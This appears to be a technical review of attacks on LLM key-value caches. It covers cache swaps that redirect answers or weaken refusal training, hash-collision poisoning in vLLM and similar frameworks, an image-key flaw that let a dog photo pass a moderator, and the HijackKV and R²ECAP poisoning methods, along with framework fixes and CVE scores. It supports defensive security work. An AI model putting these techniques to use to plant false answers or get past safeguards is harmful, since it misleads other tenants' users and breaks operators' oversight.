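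The shifts took several forms. Sometimes the model turned to stars at once and stayed there. Sometimes it turned to stars, came back to coffee, and alternated between the two. In other runs it went on about espresso for hundreds of tokens before changing the subject abruptly. Ganesh and colleagues show how unpredictable this was with three runs of the 8-billion-parameter model that differed only in the size of the swap, made at about token 819:

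- With 25% of the cache replaced, the model stayed on coffee for roughly 800 more tokens, moved on to stars, and mentioned both in its conclusion.
- With 50% replaced, the output collapsed into repetition of strings such as "1000" until it reached the length limit.
- With 75% replaced, the model switched to nebulae, supernovae and black holes immediately, but near the end it produced a neat table of coffee extraction variables and their effects.

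The results show that an attacker could not count on getting a fluent answer, but one run per setting is too few to show that a half-sized swap is especially destructive. The delayed shift may also explain why the shortest answers had the fewest shifts (15, compared with 28 at the middle length). A 1,024-token answer has at most 819 tokens left after the earliest swap, so a delayed shift might not have had room to appear.

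Ganesh and colleagues take the fact that the table about coffee survived the swap as evidence that the model plans the structure of its answer early and stores the plan in the cache. A simpler explanation is that the model could still attend to the user's question at any point, and that question, which asked for variables and their expected effects, was practically a request for a table. The swap replaced the most recent 75% of the cache but left roughly the first 200 positions intact, including the question.

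The finding that only full-layer swaps work is also tentative, because the experiment tested nothing between 25% and 100% of the layers and never swapped the middle ones alone. *Knowledge Packs* reports that editing values in the middle third of the layers, 12 of 36, steered the output as effectively as editing them in every layer. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression* (2026) describes carrying over a persona by replacing keys and values only in layers 9 to 20. Neither intervention aimed to change the subject, but these results make it doubtful that an attacker would need every layer. The partial swaps did have a minor effect. When Ganesh and colleagues overwrote the last quarter of the layers while a model was writing item 8 of a numbered list, the model started again from item 6.

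The success rate might also depend on how carefully the attacker handles positions. The published procedure copies the star keys without rotating them to match their new positions. Unless the software corrects this elsewhere, the model processes the star text as if it were at the very start of the conversation, in the same positions as the real question. Position errors of this kind lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 78.0% in a question-answering test in *Knowledge Packs* that joined separately computed caches.

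Replacing the entire cache would be more powerful than any of these partial swaps. After prefill, the earlier text influences the model only through the cache, so if someone replaced a prompt's entire cache with the same model's cache for another prompt, the model would continue as though it had received the other prompt. An attacker who kept the states of the victim's question and replaced the states before it would have roughly the power to secretly rewrite the instructions. That could well be enough to produce a chosen false answer, but Ganesh and colleagues used one harmless pair of subjects and did not test this.

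### Weakening refusals

Models learn during training to refuse harmful requests, and rewriting a prompt does not always make them comply. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that replacing the cache can make them comply, particularly if the new cache comes from a different model.

*Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which one model reads the prompt and another writes the answer. A small pretrained program called a mapper translates the first model's cache into a form the second can use. The answering model itself processes only the last token of the prompt. Baser and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model family, mapper and training data on 240 harmful requests. When answering models read these requests themselves, they complied with 19% to 30%, depending on the model.

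With two ordinary models and no attacker, the handoff significantly raised compliance in 13 of the 24 combinations, by up to 24.6 percentage points. It lowered compliance in four combinations from the Llama family. Baser and colleagues then replaced the reading model with a publicly available version with its refusal training removed. Compliance rose in all 24 combinations, by 16.3 to 45.4 points, even though the answering model's weights and the wording of the requests stayed the same.

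The altered reader raised compliance by at least 16 points more than the ordinary one did through the same mapper, so loss of quality in translation can't account for the increase. Baser and colleagues also measured an internal signal associated with refusal, on a scale where harmless prompts average 0 and harmful ones average 1. At the last token of the prompt, the signal was about 0.7 when the answering model read a harmful request itself and 0.2 to 0.4 when it used the altered reader's cache. The answering model evidently based much of its decision to refuse on states another model had computed.

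In these tests the attacker was the person making the harmful request. A second experiment by the same team is closer to the case of an innocent user. It used Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to ignore instructions that a third party has planted in a document. On its own, Meta-SecAlign followed 0.4% of planted instructions to print a harmless phrase. When the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B computed the cache and Meta-SecAlign only wrote the answer, with no mapper involved, the rate rose to 31.9%, close to the 34.7% for the ordinary model alone. Nearly all of the protection depended on which model filled the cache, which is a good reason to include the identity of the model and any adapter in the serving software's cache key.

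Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned (further trained) three models to behave in particular ways, then swapped caches between the original models and their fine-tuned versions. One version refused harmless requests. Its cache made the original model refuse them too, and the original's cache largely stopped the fine-tuned version from refusing. Habits such as always answering in German also transferred with the cache, while skills such as extracting structured records mostly stayed with the weights. The cache's influence was strongest at a few positions in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the markers around each message. Many users' prompts open with the same system prompt, so the cached states at these positions are also among those that servers share most widely.

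The strength of the training made a difference, though. When Loos and Eberle raised the learning rate tenfold, one model still refused 100% of the time with the original model's cache. Commercial safety training is far more extensive than this fine-tuning, but work by Lin and colleagues, summarised by Loos and Eberle, suggests that it may still be vulnerable. Lin and colleagues reused the caches of base models, which have had no instruction training, in their instruction-trained versions, and most of the models tested became more harmful. Replacing values had a larger effect than replacing keys, which is consistent with the steering experiments.

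Even deleting entries can weaken refusals. Some operators discard less important parts of the cache to save memory, and *AnchorKV* (2026) reports that this raised the success rate of one automated method for defeating refusals on Llama-3.1-8B from 44% to 51%, and from 30% to 63% when the method used a different model to write its prompts. Another method hardly benefited. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *When Efficiency Meets Safety* that compressing the cache made some attacks fail and strengthened others. These studies didn't involve tampering, but they show that refusals can depend on entries that seem dispensable when an operator measures only accuracy.

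These experiments all changed how readily a model complied, but someone still had to ask for the harmful content or plant the instruction. To give an innocent user a specific dangerous answer, an attacker would also have to supply that content, perhaps through inserted states of the kind Ganesh and colleagues used. None of the experiments both changed compliance and supplied the content.

### Whether such an attacker has already won

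In the experiments as the researchers ran them, the attacker controls the inference engine and so doesn't need to tamper with the cache. Changing the weights or the finished answer would be more reliable than a swap that sometimes produces a page of repeated digits. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) classifies History Swapping as an attack that requires access to the system while it runs, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that whether an attacker can get that access depends on how the operator isolates and secures the system.

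But caches now leave the engine, and Ganesh and colleagues assume an attacker who reaches them in storage or in transit between a processor's protected area and an accelerator outside it. Brito and Baquero distinguish an attacker who controls the machine that computes a cache from one who can only alter the cache in transit. The second attacker may have no access to the weights or the finished answer. Baser and colleagues add that prefill may run on a machine outside the operator's control, in which case the attacker could supply a false cache from the start.

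Caches are also harder to check than weights. A model's weights stay the same, so an operator can compare them with a known fingerprint. The right contents of a cache depend on the prompt, and as *KVShareArena* (2026) notes, a reader can't easily verify a cache that another party wrote. Altered weights would affect every user and might show up in routine tests, whereas an altered cache affects only the requests that load it. The model also generates the bad answer itself when its cache is altered, so the engine's logs match what the user received. They wouldn't match if an attacker replaced the finished answer.

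The reply is therefore sound in principle, but it covers some experiments better than others. Replacing 600 cached positions for a model like Llama-3.1-8B means writing about 75 MiB. Someone who can write to a cache store can do this easily, but an attacker who can only flip occasional bits in memory cannot. A store could also return another model's states, as in the experiments on refusals.

The timing of History Swapping matches real serving less closely. Ganesh and colleagues made every swap in the middle of an answer, but a server normally loads stored states, or receives them from a prefill machine, before the answer begins. The closest realistic case is a long conversation in which the server saves the cache after one answer and reloads it for the next question. An attacker could alter the saved cache of earlier turns before the server reloads it. Ganesh and colleagues tested only single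 questions, and they name longer conversations as the natural next experiment.

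## False cache hits from colliding hashes

A tenant who can only send requests can't overwrite cached states, but may still be able to make the engine load the wrong ones. In vLLM and other engines that find cached blocks by hash, this happens when an attacker's text has the same hash as a victim's. Wu, Ying and colleagues, in *Cache Me, Catch You* (2026), found such a collision in about half an hour on two processor cores and used it against their own vLLM server.

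### From one user's text to another's answer

The attacker sends a prompt that matches the victim's up to one block and then differs. The server runs the model on it as usual and stores the block's states under its key. When the victim's prompt arrives, its corresponding block hashes to the same key, so the engine reuses the attacker's block without comparing the tokens. The stored states are correct for the attacker's text, so a checksum on them would pass.

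The damage can extend beyond the colliding block. Because the keys are chained, the two prompts keep producing equal keys after a collision until their later tokens differ. If both continue with the same instructions, the victim's request also loads the attacker's states for those instructions, which the model computed with the false block in its context. The model then processes the victim's own question normally, but the question's tokens attend to the false states.

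This is closer to real serving than the History Swapping experiments because the inserted states are coherent, cover every layer, occupy the right positions and are in place before the answer begins.

### Why the choice of hash matters

vLLM's keys used to be 64-bit numbers, of which there are about $1.8\times10^{19}$, so accidental collisions were extremely rare. OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), the project's advisory as republished in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, considers a cache holding 50,000 messages of 300 tokens each. At 16 tokens per block, that is 937,500 cached blocks, and each new request looks up about 19 more. The expected number of requests before a collision is

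$$\frac{2^{64}}{937{,}500\times 18.75}\approx 10^{12}$$

or one trillion. An older version of vLLM's documentation called a collision "nearly impossible", which was fair for accidents.

Attackers could create collisions deliberately in vLLM because it used a non-cryptographic hash. Programmers design such functions to be fast and to spread data evenly. The functions mix the input with a few simple arithmetic operations, and someone who knows the function can undo many of them. An attacker can therefore work towards a chosen key instead of guessing. Wu and colleagues did this in 30 minutes, whereas hitting a particular 64-bit key at a billion guesses a second would take nearly 600 years on average.

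Cryptographers design hash functions such as SHA-256 to make collisions hard to find, and nobody knows a useful shortcut. Wu and colleagues estimate that finding any two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash would take $2^{128}$ computations, and finding an input that matches a particular hash would take $2^{255}$. At a trillion computations a second, even the easier task would take about $10^{19}$ years.

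The attacker must also be able to predict the victim's key. vLLM relied on Python's built-in `hash()`, which randomizes the hashes of strings each time a program starts but not those of integers, and tokens are integers. The only unpredictable input was the hash of Python's `None` object, which started the chain and used to depend on the object's address in memory. Python 3.12 made that hash a constant, so affected vLLM servers running Python 3.12 computed identical keys for identical text, and an attacker could search for collisions entirely offline.

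### The laboratory attack

Wu and colleagues surveyed ten frameworks, seven of which reuse attention states. They found five of the seven open to collisions between text prefixes. vLLM and LMDeploy used Python's built-in hash, AIBrix and Text Generation Inference (TGI) used xxHash, and Alibaba's rtp-llm used a Jenkins hash. The three frameworks that don't reuse attention states provide semantic caches, which store whole answers and return them for questions with a similar meaning. Attacks on semantic caches, such as the one in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026), use a different mechanism.

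From the survey they derived four rules for a safe cache:

1. If the software converts two inputs to the same bytes, the inputs must mean the same thing.
2. Keys belonging to different tenants or groups must differ.
3. Different bytes must get different keys, apart from a negligible chance of collision.
4. The cache may return an entry only if the match satisfies the other rules.

vLLM's text keys broke the third rule. A weak hash can undermine the second one too. If the software mixes a tenant's name into the key and the attacker can guess the name, the attacker can look for a collision with that tenant's keys in the same way as before.

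In their main test, Wu and colleagues ran vLLM 0.6.4 on Python 3.12 with the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They copied the structure of xAI's published system prompt for its Grok 3 chatbot and targeted the 16-token block starting at token 912, which contains the date. Their replacement block held a false statement about the name of a popular software package, plus a few filler tokens that made the keys match. Each collision cost about $0.05 at Amazon's cloud prices.

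The hit rate was 100%, as expected, because equal keys always match, but a cache hit doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. Wu and colleagues report that the planted text changed the model's later output, but they give no attack success rate. The model still processes the victim's own final tokens, and they note that the resulting answer differs from what either the attacker's or the victim's prompt would have produced.

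Wu and colleagues also ran two tests against an automated code reviewer built on the same server. In the first, the reviewer warned about code that loaded a malicious package, but it gave no warning when they had first submitted harmless code with a matching key. In the second, the malicious block had the same key as an earlier, harmless block in the same submission, so the model had no access to the malicious block's contents and the review again found nothing wrong. Each test is a single worked example, so they show that the method can succeed but not how reliably. Attacking the reviewer is easier than attacking another user because the attacker writes both colliding texts and needs to know only the reviewer's fixed instructions.

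### What an attacker would need

An attacker targeting other users must know every token of the target prompt from its start to the end of the chosen block. This rules out most private conversations, but operators' system prompts are often public or leaked, and the tokenizers are usually public.

The attacker and the victim must use the same cache. In a service with many engines, each with its own GPU cache, the attacker would have to plant the false block on every engine to reach all users. A shared cache tier might spread the block further, depending on how the connector computes its own keys.

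The false entry must also be in the cache before the genuine one. A popular system prompt is almost always there already, so the attacker's block would match the genuine entry and the engine would never store the false version. Wu and colleagues found a gap in this protection because Grok, Kimi, Qwen and OpenAI's chat service put the date in their system prompts, which changes the keys every day. An attacker who submitted the next day's version shortly before midnight could place the false entry in the cache before the genuine one, and they argue that it could then serve users for 24 hours. They tried the method only on their own server and don't know which hash functions OpenAI uses.

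A false entry would probably stay cached, because vLLM evicts the blocks unused for longest and each victim's request counts as a use. Restarting the server would clear the entry from GPU memory.

Wu and colleagues also assume that the attacker can send unlimited queries. Rate limits would make the timing harder, but they wouldn't slow the search for a collision, which runs on the attacker's own computer.

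### Images with the same key

Even with a strong hash function, different inputs can share a cache key if the software leaves out part of what it should hash. According to OSV's *GHSA-c65p-x677-fgj6* (2025), vLLM versions from 0.7.0 up to 0.9.0 used BLAKE3, a cryptographic hash, but computed an image's key from its raw pixel data alone (CVE-2025-46722). An image of 30 by 100 pixels and one of 100 by 30 could therefore have the same key, as could two images that used the same colour numbers with different palettes. Wu and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a moderator for a cat lovers' club that had to reject pictures of dogs. They changed the dimensions of a dog photo until it was unrecognisable, and the model found no dog in it. When they sent the original photo, the server reused the data from the distorted one, and the model again found no dog. The attack didn't require searching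 for a hash collision. vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.9.0 by converting images to a standard colour format and including their dimensions in the key.

### How the frameworks responded

NVD's *CVE-2025-25183*, the US government's record of the text flaw, dates from 7 February 2025 and advises users to upgrade to vLLM 0.7.2. That version starts the hash chain with a value that changes each time the server starts. vLLM (2025) did this by replacing the object `None` with the string `'None'`, because Python randomises string hashes.

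An attacker who doesn't know the starting value can't compute the victim's keys in advance. Wu and colleagues estimate that hitting any of 1.25 million cached blocks by chance would take about $2^{40}$ messages and cost $88 million. Hitting one particular block would take 1.25 million times as many messages. The estimate assumes that the attacker has no better method than guessing, which isn't guaranteed because the hash function was never designed to resist attack.

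SHA-256 removes that doubt, but the developers worried about speed and memory. A proposal on vLLM's forum, *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, timed both hashes on 50,000 tokens. On an Apple M2 processor, the built-in hash took 0.83 milliseconds and SHA-256 took 3.64. On a slower Intel server, they took about 1.5 and 7.8 milliseconds. Prefill for that many tokens can take seconds, so users would hardly notice the extra milliseconds. *Support SHA256 as hash function in prefix caching* (dr75, 2025) contributed the code in March 2025. vLLM offered SHA-256 as an option from version 0.8.3, advised operators with several tenants to turn it on, and made it the default in version 0.11.

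The random starting value had also caused a practical problem, because servers that share a cache need to compute the same keys and the value differed on every machine. LMCache's *示例:在多个 LLM 之间共享 KV Cache*, a Chinese-language guide to sharing caches between servers, tells operators to set Python's random seed to 0 in every process. LMCache's configuration reference lists Python's built-in hash function as the default. An operator who followed both would bring back the predictable keys that vLLM had just removed, in a cache that serves several machines. The guide covers a mode of LMCache that the project has since deprecated. PeaBrane asked vLLM to use SHA-256 everywhere so that operators who coordinate several engines with NVIDIA's Dynamo would no longer need a fixed seed.

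Operators can still choose a weaker hash. vLLM now offers a 128-bit version of xxHash for speed, with a warning that collisions could leak private information between tenants.

The other frameworks have moved at different speeds:

| Framework | How it matched text prefixes when surveyed | Open to text collisions | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Python's built-in hash | Yes | Random start in 0.7.2, SHA-256 by default from 0.11 |
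| AIBrix | xxHash with a fixed seed | Yes | Random seed, fixed in 0.3.0 |
| LMDeploy | Python's built-in hash | Yes | Confirmed the flaw; Wu and colleagues list no fix |
| rtp-llm | Jenkins hash | Yes | Confirmed the flaw; Wu and colleagues list no fix |
| TGI | xxHash | Yes | Not on the researchers' list of notified projects |
| TensorRT-LLM | FNV-like hash | No | Adopted the corrected method for image keys |
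| SGLang | Comparison of tokens | No | Confirmed a flaw in its image keys |

TensorRT-LLM's entry shows that a weak hash isn't necessarily a vulnerability. If an engine uses the hash to find a likely match quickly and then compares the tokens, a collision wastes a little time but doesn't load the wrong states.

AIBrix manages groups of vLLM servers. In *Vllm aibrix 0.2.0 prefix cache reuse*, kexinoh (2025) proposed that all machines in a cluster share a secret seed, which would keep keys consistent without making them predictable to outsiders. The flaw may have been less serious in AIBrix than in vLLM. NVD's *CVE-2025-1953* (2025) places it in the gateway's index of cached prefixes. A false match in an index used for routing would probably send a request to the wrong server but not give it the wrong cached states.

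A similar use may explain why other projects still use fast hashes. In May 2026, leipanhz (2026) submitted a change to llm-d, another project for running models across a cluster, that uses the fast hash FNV by default and offers SHA-256 as an alternative for compatibility with vLLM.

By 2026, most newly reported collisions involved images. SGLang compares tokens, but an image has none, so it inserts a number derived from the image's hash. NVIDIA's *Multimodal KV Routing* shows that this number has only $2^{30}$ possible values, about a billion. With around 39,000 different images, there is an even chance that two share a number. SGLang would then treat those two as the same image if the surrounding text also matched.

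SGLang's separate cache of processed images has a related problem. VulDB's *sgl-project/ sglang 0.5.11 Cache Poisoning* reports that the software keeps only 64 bits of a SHA-256 hash and leaves the data's shape and type out of the hash. OSV's *CVE-2026-10775* (2026), last updated on 28 October 2026, lists a fix as still awaiting acceptance. VulDB's *PaddlePaddle FastDeploy 2.4.1_20260331_0 hash collision* describes the same omission in FastDeploy, another serving framework, a year after vLLM had fixed its own.

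LMCache had the weakest key. VulDB's *LMCache 729ff73 Cache poisoning* reports that it cut image identifiers to 16 bits, leaving 65,536 possible values. In a test of that one function, the first collision came after an average of 258 identifiers. If many users ask the same question about different pictures, some could get answers about someone else's picture even without an attack. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3480* lists all versions up to 0.4.6 as affected and describes the fix as awaiting acceptance.

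### Why the severity score was only 2.6

The official severity score for CVE-2025-25183 is 2.6 out of 10, although the laboratory attack hit the cache every time. Wu and colleagues got that 100% hit rate after arranging for the attacker to know the prompt, share the cache and store the false entry first. The severity score also takes into account how hard those conditions are to meet.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) computes the score from a few fixed categories. The scorers assumed that someone with an ordinary account could attack over the network, but that the attack was complex and required some action by a victim, presumably sending the matching prompt. These choices give 1.2 points for exploitability. They rated the impact as low for integrity and none for confidentiality or availability, which gives 1.4 points. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-25183* explains that low integrity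 impact means an attacker can change some data, but only to a limited extent.

That last judgement is debatable, since an attacker who replaces part of a system prompt may influence the answers of everyone who shares it. But a high integrity rating alone would have raised the score only to 4.8, in the middle of the scale, because the attack requires demanding conditions. The official score also assumes no loss of confidentiality, although according to the forum proposal for SHA-256, collisions could leak one user's context to another.

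Scores for the image flaws vary even more. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722* scores vLLM's image flaw at 4.2, with a low effect on confidentiality and none on integrity. That is hard to reconcile with the dog photo that passed moderation. NVD scores the flaw at 7.3, as reproduced by CIRCL (2025), because it treats the attack as simple and possible without an account, and includes an effect on integrity.

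The person who reported the LMCache flaw proposed a severity score of 7.4, while OSV lists 3.6 under the same version of the scoring system. The lower score is based on a complex attack that requires an account and local access to the machine and has a low effect on integrity. The reporter assumed a simple attack over the network, with no account and a high effect on integrity. The assumption of local access doesn't fit a public service that accepts images and runs LMCache behind it, because an ordinary request can reach the flawed function. Correcting that assumption alone would raise the lower score only to 4.2.

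## Reused text chunks that carry an attacker's context

Position-independent reuse can give a victim states that encode an attacker's text even when the chunk matches word for word, whereas a hash collision makes an engine load states for the wrong text. In *HijackKV*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of reuse in laboratory tests and made three models give a chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time. The attack needs only ordinary requests, but it works only on servers that store and share chunks in a particular way.

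### Why the same words have different cached states

Suppose a prompt contains a passage $A$ followed by a passage $B$. For a token at position $p$ in $B$, the output of one head in the first layer is

$$o_p=\sum_{j\in A}a_{pj}v_j+\sum_{j\in B,\;j\le p}a_{pj}v_j$$

The token's cached entries in later layers depend on $o_p$, so they partly encode $A$. If the model had processed $B$ alone, the first sum would be missing.

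For example, a token in $B$ might give 40% of its attention to a token in $A$ with value −3, and the other 60% to tokens in $B$ with value +1. The output is −0.6, whereas without $A$ it would be +1. If the server then deletes the entries for $A$ and keeps those for $B$, the second-layer entries it keeps for that token were still computed from −0.6.

Zhu, Jung and Szyller give names to the two versions in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*. The conditioned cache $C_B^{\text{cond}}$ holds the entries for $B$ that the model computed after $A$, and the plain cache $C_B^{\text{plain}}$ holds those it computed for $B$ alone. Once the software has rotated the keys to the same positions, the difference

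$$\Delta_B=C_B^{\text{cond}}-C_B^{\text{plain}}$$

is what $A$ left behind in $B$.

When Zhang and colleagues put various texts in front of a passage, its keys typically changed by about 50% and its values by about 25%. They also found that adding about 20% noise to cached entries was enough to change a model's output. They conclude that position-independent reuse is inherently insecure. But a large change doesn't by itself give an attacker control. When the researchers put random tokens in front of a passage, the model never gave the target answer.

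Zhu and colleagues ran a small experiment to test whether $\Delta_B$ can carry specific information. They wrote pairs of earlier texts that differed only in one value, such as a number, and followed them with a passage that mentioned neither value. They then added the resulting differences to the passage's cached entries in Qwen2.5-7B and asked about the value. In 83 of 96 cases, the model's preference moved towards the value in the deleted earlier text. On average, swapping one deleted text for the other roughly doubled the odds of the corresponding answer, although for arithmetic questions the odds rose by only about 10%.

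### A cache key that leaves out the context

In this example, an attacker sends two chunks of text, their own text followed by a company's returns policy. A victim later sends their own notes, the same policy chunk and a question.

| Request | Text before the policy | Key under prefix caching | Key under position-independent reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's | Attacker's text | Hash of attacker's text and policy | Hash of policy |
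| Victim's | Victim's notes | Hash of notes and policy | Hash of policy |

With exact prefix caching, the cache keys differ, so the model recomputes the policy's states after the victim's notes. A victim whose prompt began with the policy would also miss the attacker's entry. Barring a hash collision, only requests that contain the attacker's text in the same place could load that entry, and its states are correct for those requests.

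With position-independent reuse, the lookup keys for a chunk match even when different text came before it. The victim's request then loads cached states that the model computed after the attacker's text, although that text appears nowhere in the victim's prompt. A filter on the prompt or a checksum on the stored states would not catch this, just as neither would catch a hash collision.

LMCache's *Blending*, a guide to a mode the project has since deprecated, contains an example of the same storage pattern. A program sends a prompt with chunks 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and LMCache stores each chunk's states separately. The program then sends the chunks in the order 2, 1, 3, and LMCache reuses all three. The stored states for chunk 2 encode chunk 1, which now comes after it. This is harmless here because one program writes both prompts, but it becomes dangerous when the prompts come from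 strangers who share the store.

### HijackKV's main result

Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can't touch the cache or add anything to a victim's prompt. The attacker must know that the service reuses chunks across users and guess a passage that victims will include, such as a page of frequently asked questions. The attacker works offline on a copy of the model to prepare a short prefix, 32 tokens by default. The prefix is meant to shape the passage's states so that the model later answers a question about the passage with a wrong answer the attacker chose. The attacker then sends the prefix and the passage to the service as an ordinary request.

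The team tested this on its own machines with Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen3-8B. It used 200 questions from each of four collections, two general and two medical. Each question came with a passage containing the answer, and another language model picked a plausible wrong answer as the target. In the paper's example, the passage says that a Japanese rock band formed in Fujioka, and the attacker's answer is Tokyo. The question printed beside it, presumably by mistake, asks which of two people was born first. The altered states made up 30% of the victim's context, and the server recomputed either 10% of the reused tokens or none.

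The 94% success rate in the paper's abstract matches the average share of answers that changed in any way. Counting only answers that match the attacker's choice, the same results average 90%. The rate was 96% when the server recomputed nothing and 88% when it used CacheBlend, the method of Yao and colleagues. The chosen-answer rate is the better measure, because reuse changes some answers even without an attack. Reuse with no attack and no recomputation lowered Llama's accuracy from 73% to 58% on one collection.

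On the same collection, the optimised prefix produced the chosen answer for every question, while a short instruction to give that answer worked 17.5% of the time and a plain false statement of about 100 tokens worked 23.5% of the time. The two simpler methods need no copy of the model. Their results also suggest that contamination could happen by accident, if a user pasted a mistaken claim in front of a shared document and the server stored the document's states.

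The attacker doesn't need to predict the victim's exact wording. When the team rephrased each question in five ways, the chosen answer still appeared 94% of the time. In a programming test, the team altered the states of shared files that tell an agent how to do a task, and corrupted 95.5% of the resulting programs. The goal was to make the code begin with nonsense, which a user would notice. The team didn't try to insert a working program with a hidden flaw, which would be harder.

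### Less favourable conditions

Further tests used Llama-3.1-8B and the HotpotQA question set, and changed one condition at a time. The last row below uses a different victim model. The averages include the results without recomputation, except in the row where the server recomputed half of the reused tokens.

| Condition | Chosen answer, with CacheBlend | Chosen answer, average of methods tested |
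|---|---|---|
| Default (30% of context altered, 10% of it recomputed) | 89% | 92% |
| Only 10% of context altered | 71% | 67% |
| Half of reused tokens recomputed | 38% | 39% |
| 1,024 tokens of unrelated text before the question | 52% | 55% |
| 2,048 tokens of unrelated text before the question | 46% | 47% |
| Prefix prepared on Llama-3.1-8B, used on Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 37% |

Zhang and colleagues call the second row a 10% hit rate. It means that altered states made up a tenth of the victim's context in every test. It doesn't mean that one request in ten loaded them, so it can't tell an operator how many users an attack would reach. (The paper's text says the server recomputed 30% of reused tokens in this test, but the table of results says 10%.)

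The unrelated text stands in for the later turns of a conversation. It weakened the attack considerably, but lengthening it from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens made little further difference. A real conversation would also contain the model's own earlier answers, which the test didn't include.

The results on other models matter most for commercial services, whose weights an attacker usually can't inspect. A prefix prepared on Llama-3.1-8B produced the attacker's chosen answer 35% of the time on Qwen3-8B, 39% on Qwen3-14B and 37% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. It changed 75% of answers on that larger Llama, so an attacker would succeed more often at spoiling answers than at producing a specific false one.

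The rate was much lower on two small models, 11% on Qwen3-4B and 16% on Llama-3.2-1B. The team thinks this is because less capable models represent text differently from the model used to prepare the prefix. But Llama-3.2-3B had the highest rate of the six models, 44%, despite being slightly less accurate at the task than Qwen3-4B. Belonging to the same model family may matter more than capability, though the 1-billion-parameter Llama doesn't fit that explanation either.

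In all of these tests, the attacker's entry was already in the cache. On a real server, as with hash collisions, an honest copy of a popular passage would probably be there first. An attacker is more likely to be first with an obscure passage, but fewer victims would use it. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider moderately shared documents and code files the most practical targets. An attacker could use response times to check whether a passage is cached, and in preliminary tests a single query gave the right answer 81.4% of the time. But the query may itself cache an honest copy. The team didn't test the attack on realistic traffic, where its success rate would depend on how often the attacker's entry was cached first.

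### Poisoned reasoning in a shared store

Some experimental systems save the cached states of a model's earlier answers and load them when someone asks a similar question, so that the model can build on the earlier work. One of them, log-augmented generation, keeps only the answer's states and discards the reasoning that came before it, so by design it stores caches conditioned on the discarded text.

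Zhu and colleagues used this to build an attack called R²ECAP. The attacker gets the model to produce a misleading piece of reasoning, $R_1$, followed by an answer, $R_2$, and saves the exchange to the shared store. The system keeps the text of $R_2$ and its conditioned cache but discards $R_1$. The attacker needs only the chat interface and an ordinary user's right to save an exchange, not access to the model's weights.

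The tests used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the attack succeeded if the model chose a particular wrong letter. On the two programming datasets, MBPP and BigCodeBench, it succeeded if the model wrote a program that ran but contained a particular fault, such as sorting in descending order when the task required ascending order. The team also ran HijackKV on the same questions.

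| Model | Dataset | R²ECAP, same question | HijackKV, same question | R²ECAP, related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | GPQA | 73% | 2% | 24% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MBPP | 57% | 42% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | BigCodeBench | 61% | 18% | 28% |
| GLM-4-9B | GPQA | 79% | 68% | 22% |
| GLM-4-9B | MBPP | 71% | 16% | 46% |
| GLM-4-9B | BigCodeBench | 77% | 19% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 46% | 13% | 20% |
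| Qwen2.5-7B | MBPP | 40% | 49% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BigCodeBench | 67% | 37% | 22% |

The results for related questions are closer to real use, because an attacker rarely knows exactly what a victim will ask. But the GPQA results for these questions are about what chance would produce. A model that answered a third of the questions correctly and spread its errors evenly over the other three letters would choose the attacker's letter 22% of the time without an attack. The programming results, from 16% to 46%, are better evidence. The related tasks in each programming group had the same fault, so one saved example could apply to many of them.

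Even these rates may overstate how well the attack would work in a busy service. For each question, the system loaded the three most similar entries from the store. Zhu and colleagues describe filling the store with the attacker's entries and mention no others. In a busy service, the attacker's entries would have to compete with other users' entries for those three places.

R²ECAP also differs from HijackKV in that its saved text, $R_2$, contains the wrong answer or the faulty program, so a model might copy it even from a plain cache. To separate the effect of this text from that of the deleted reasoning, the team computed both a plain and a conditioned cache for the same $R_2$. The conditioned cache had a higher success rate for every model and dataset, which shows that the deleted reasoning contributed. But when the team used misleading reasoning and left the answer that followed it unconstrained,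 success was only 0% to 29%, so much of R²ECAP's strength comes from the text that stays in the store.

In the paper, a safety filter flagged only 1% of the saved answers. The filter looks for prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in text to take control of a model, and a program that sorts in the wrong order contains no such instructions. Running the saved programs against a few tests would probably have caught many of them.

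The success rates come from texts that the team generated and fed to the models directly. In a separate experiment, the team tried to obtain suitable pairs through conversation alone. Within 20 calls to the model, it succeeded in 91% of 90 trials when the conversation needed two responses, and in 27% when the conversation needed three. The team didn't measure the whole attack, from the first message to the victim's answer.

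### Why HijackKV did worse in that comparison

HijackKV's average in the table is 29%, far below the rates Zhang and colleagues found for their own attack. Zhu and colleagues, who describe their settings as resource-constrained, gave it 200 rounds of optimisation with 128 candidates in each. Zhang and colleagues used 250 rounds by default, and found that success rose with the number of rounds before levelling off and that checking more candidates also helped. The limited budget probably explains part of the gap, but 200 rounds is close enough to 250 that it's unlikely to explain all of it.

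The programming tasks were also harder because HijackKV had to produce a complete program with one specific fault. In the original tests, it had to produce only a letter, a yes or no, or an answer of one to three words.

The retained text may have mattered most. According to the paper, HijackKV's cache came from $R_1$, then the 32 optimised tokens, then $R_2$. If these were the same texts that R²ECAP used, adding the optimised tokens lowered success on Gemma's science questions from 73% to 2%. If HijackKV's $R_2$ was neutral instead, R²ECAP had a large advantage because its stored text already stated the answer. The paper's description fits either reading. Either way, HijackKV's 2% is so far below the 22% expected from chance that the altered cache must have disrupted the model's answers or pushed them away from the target.

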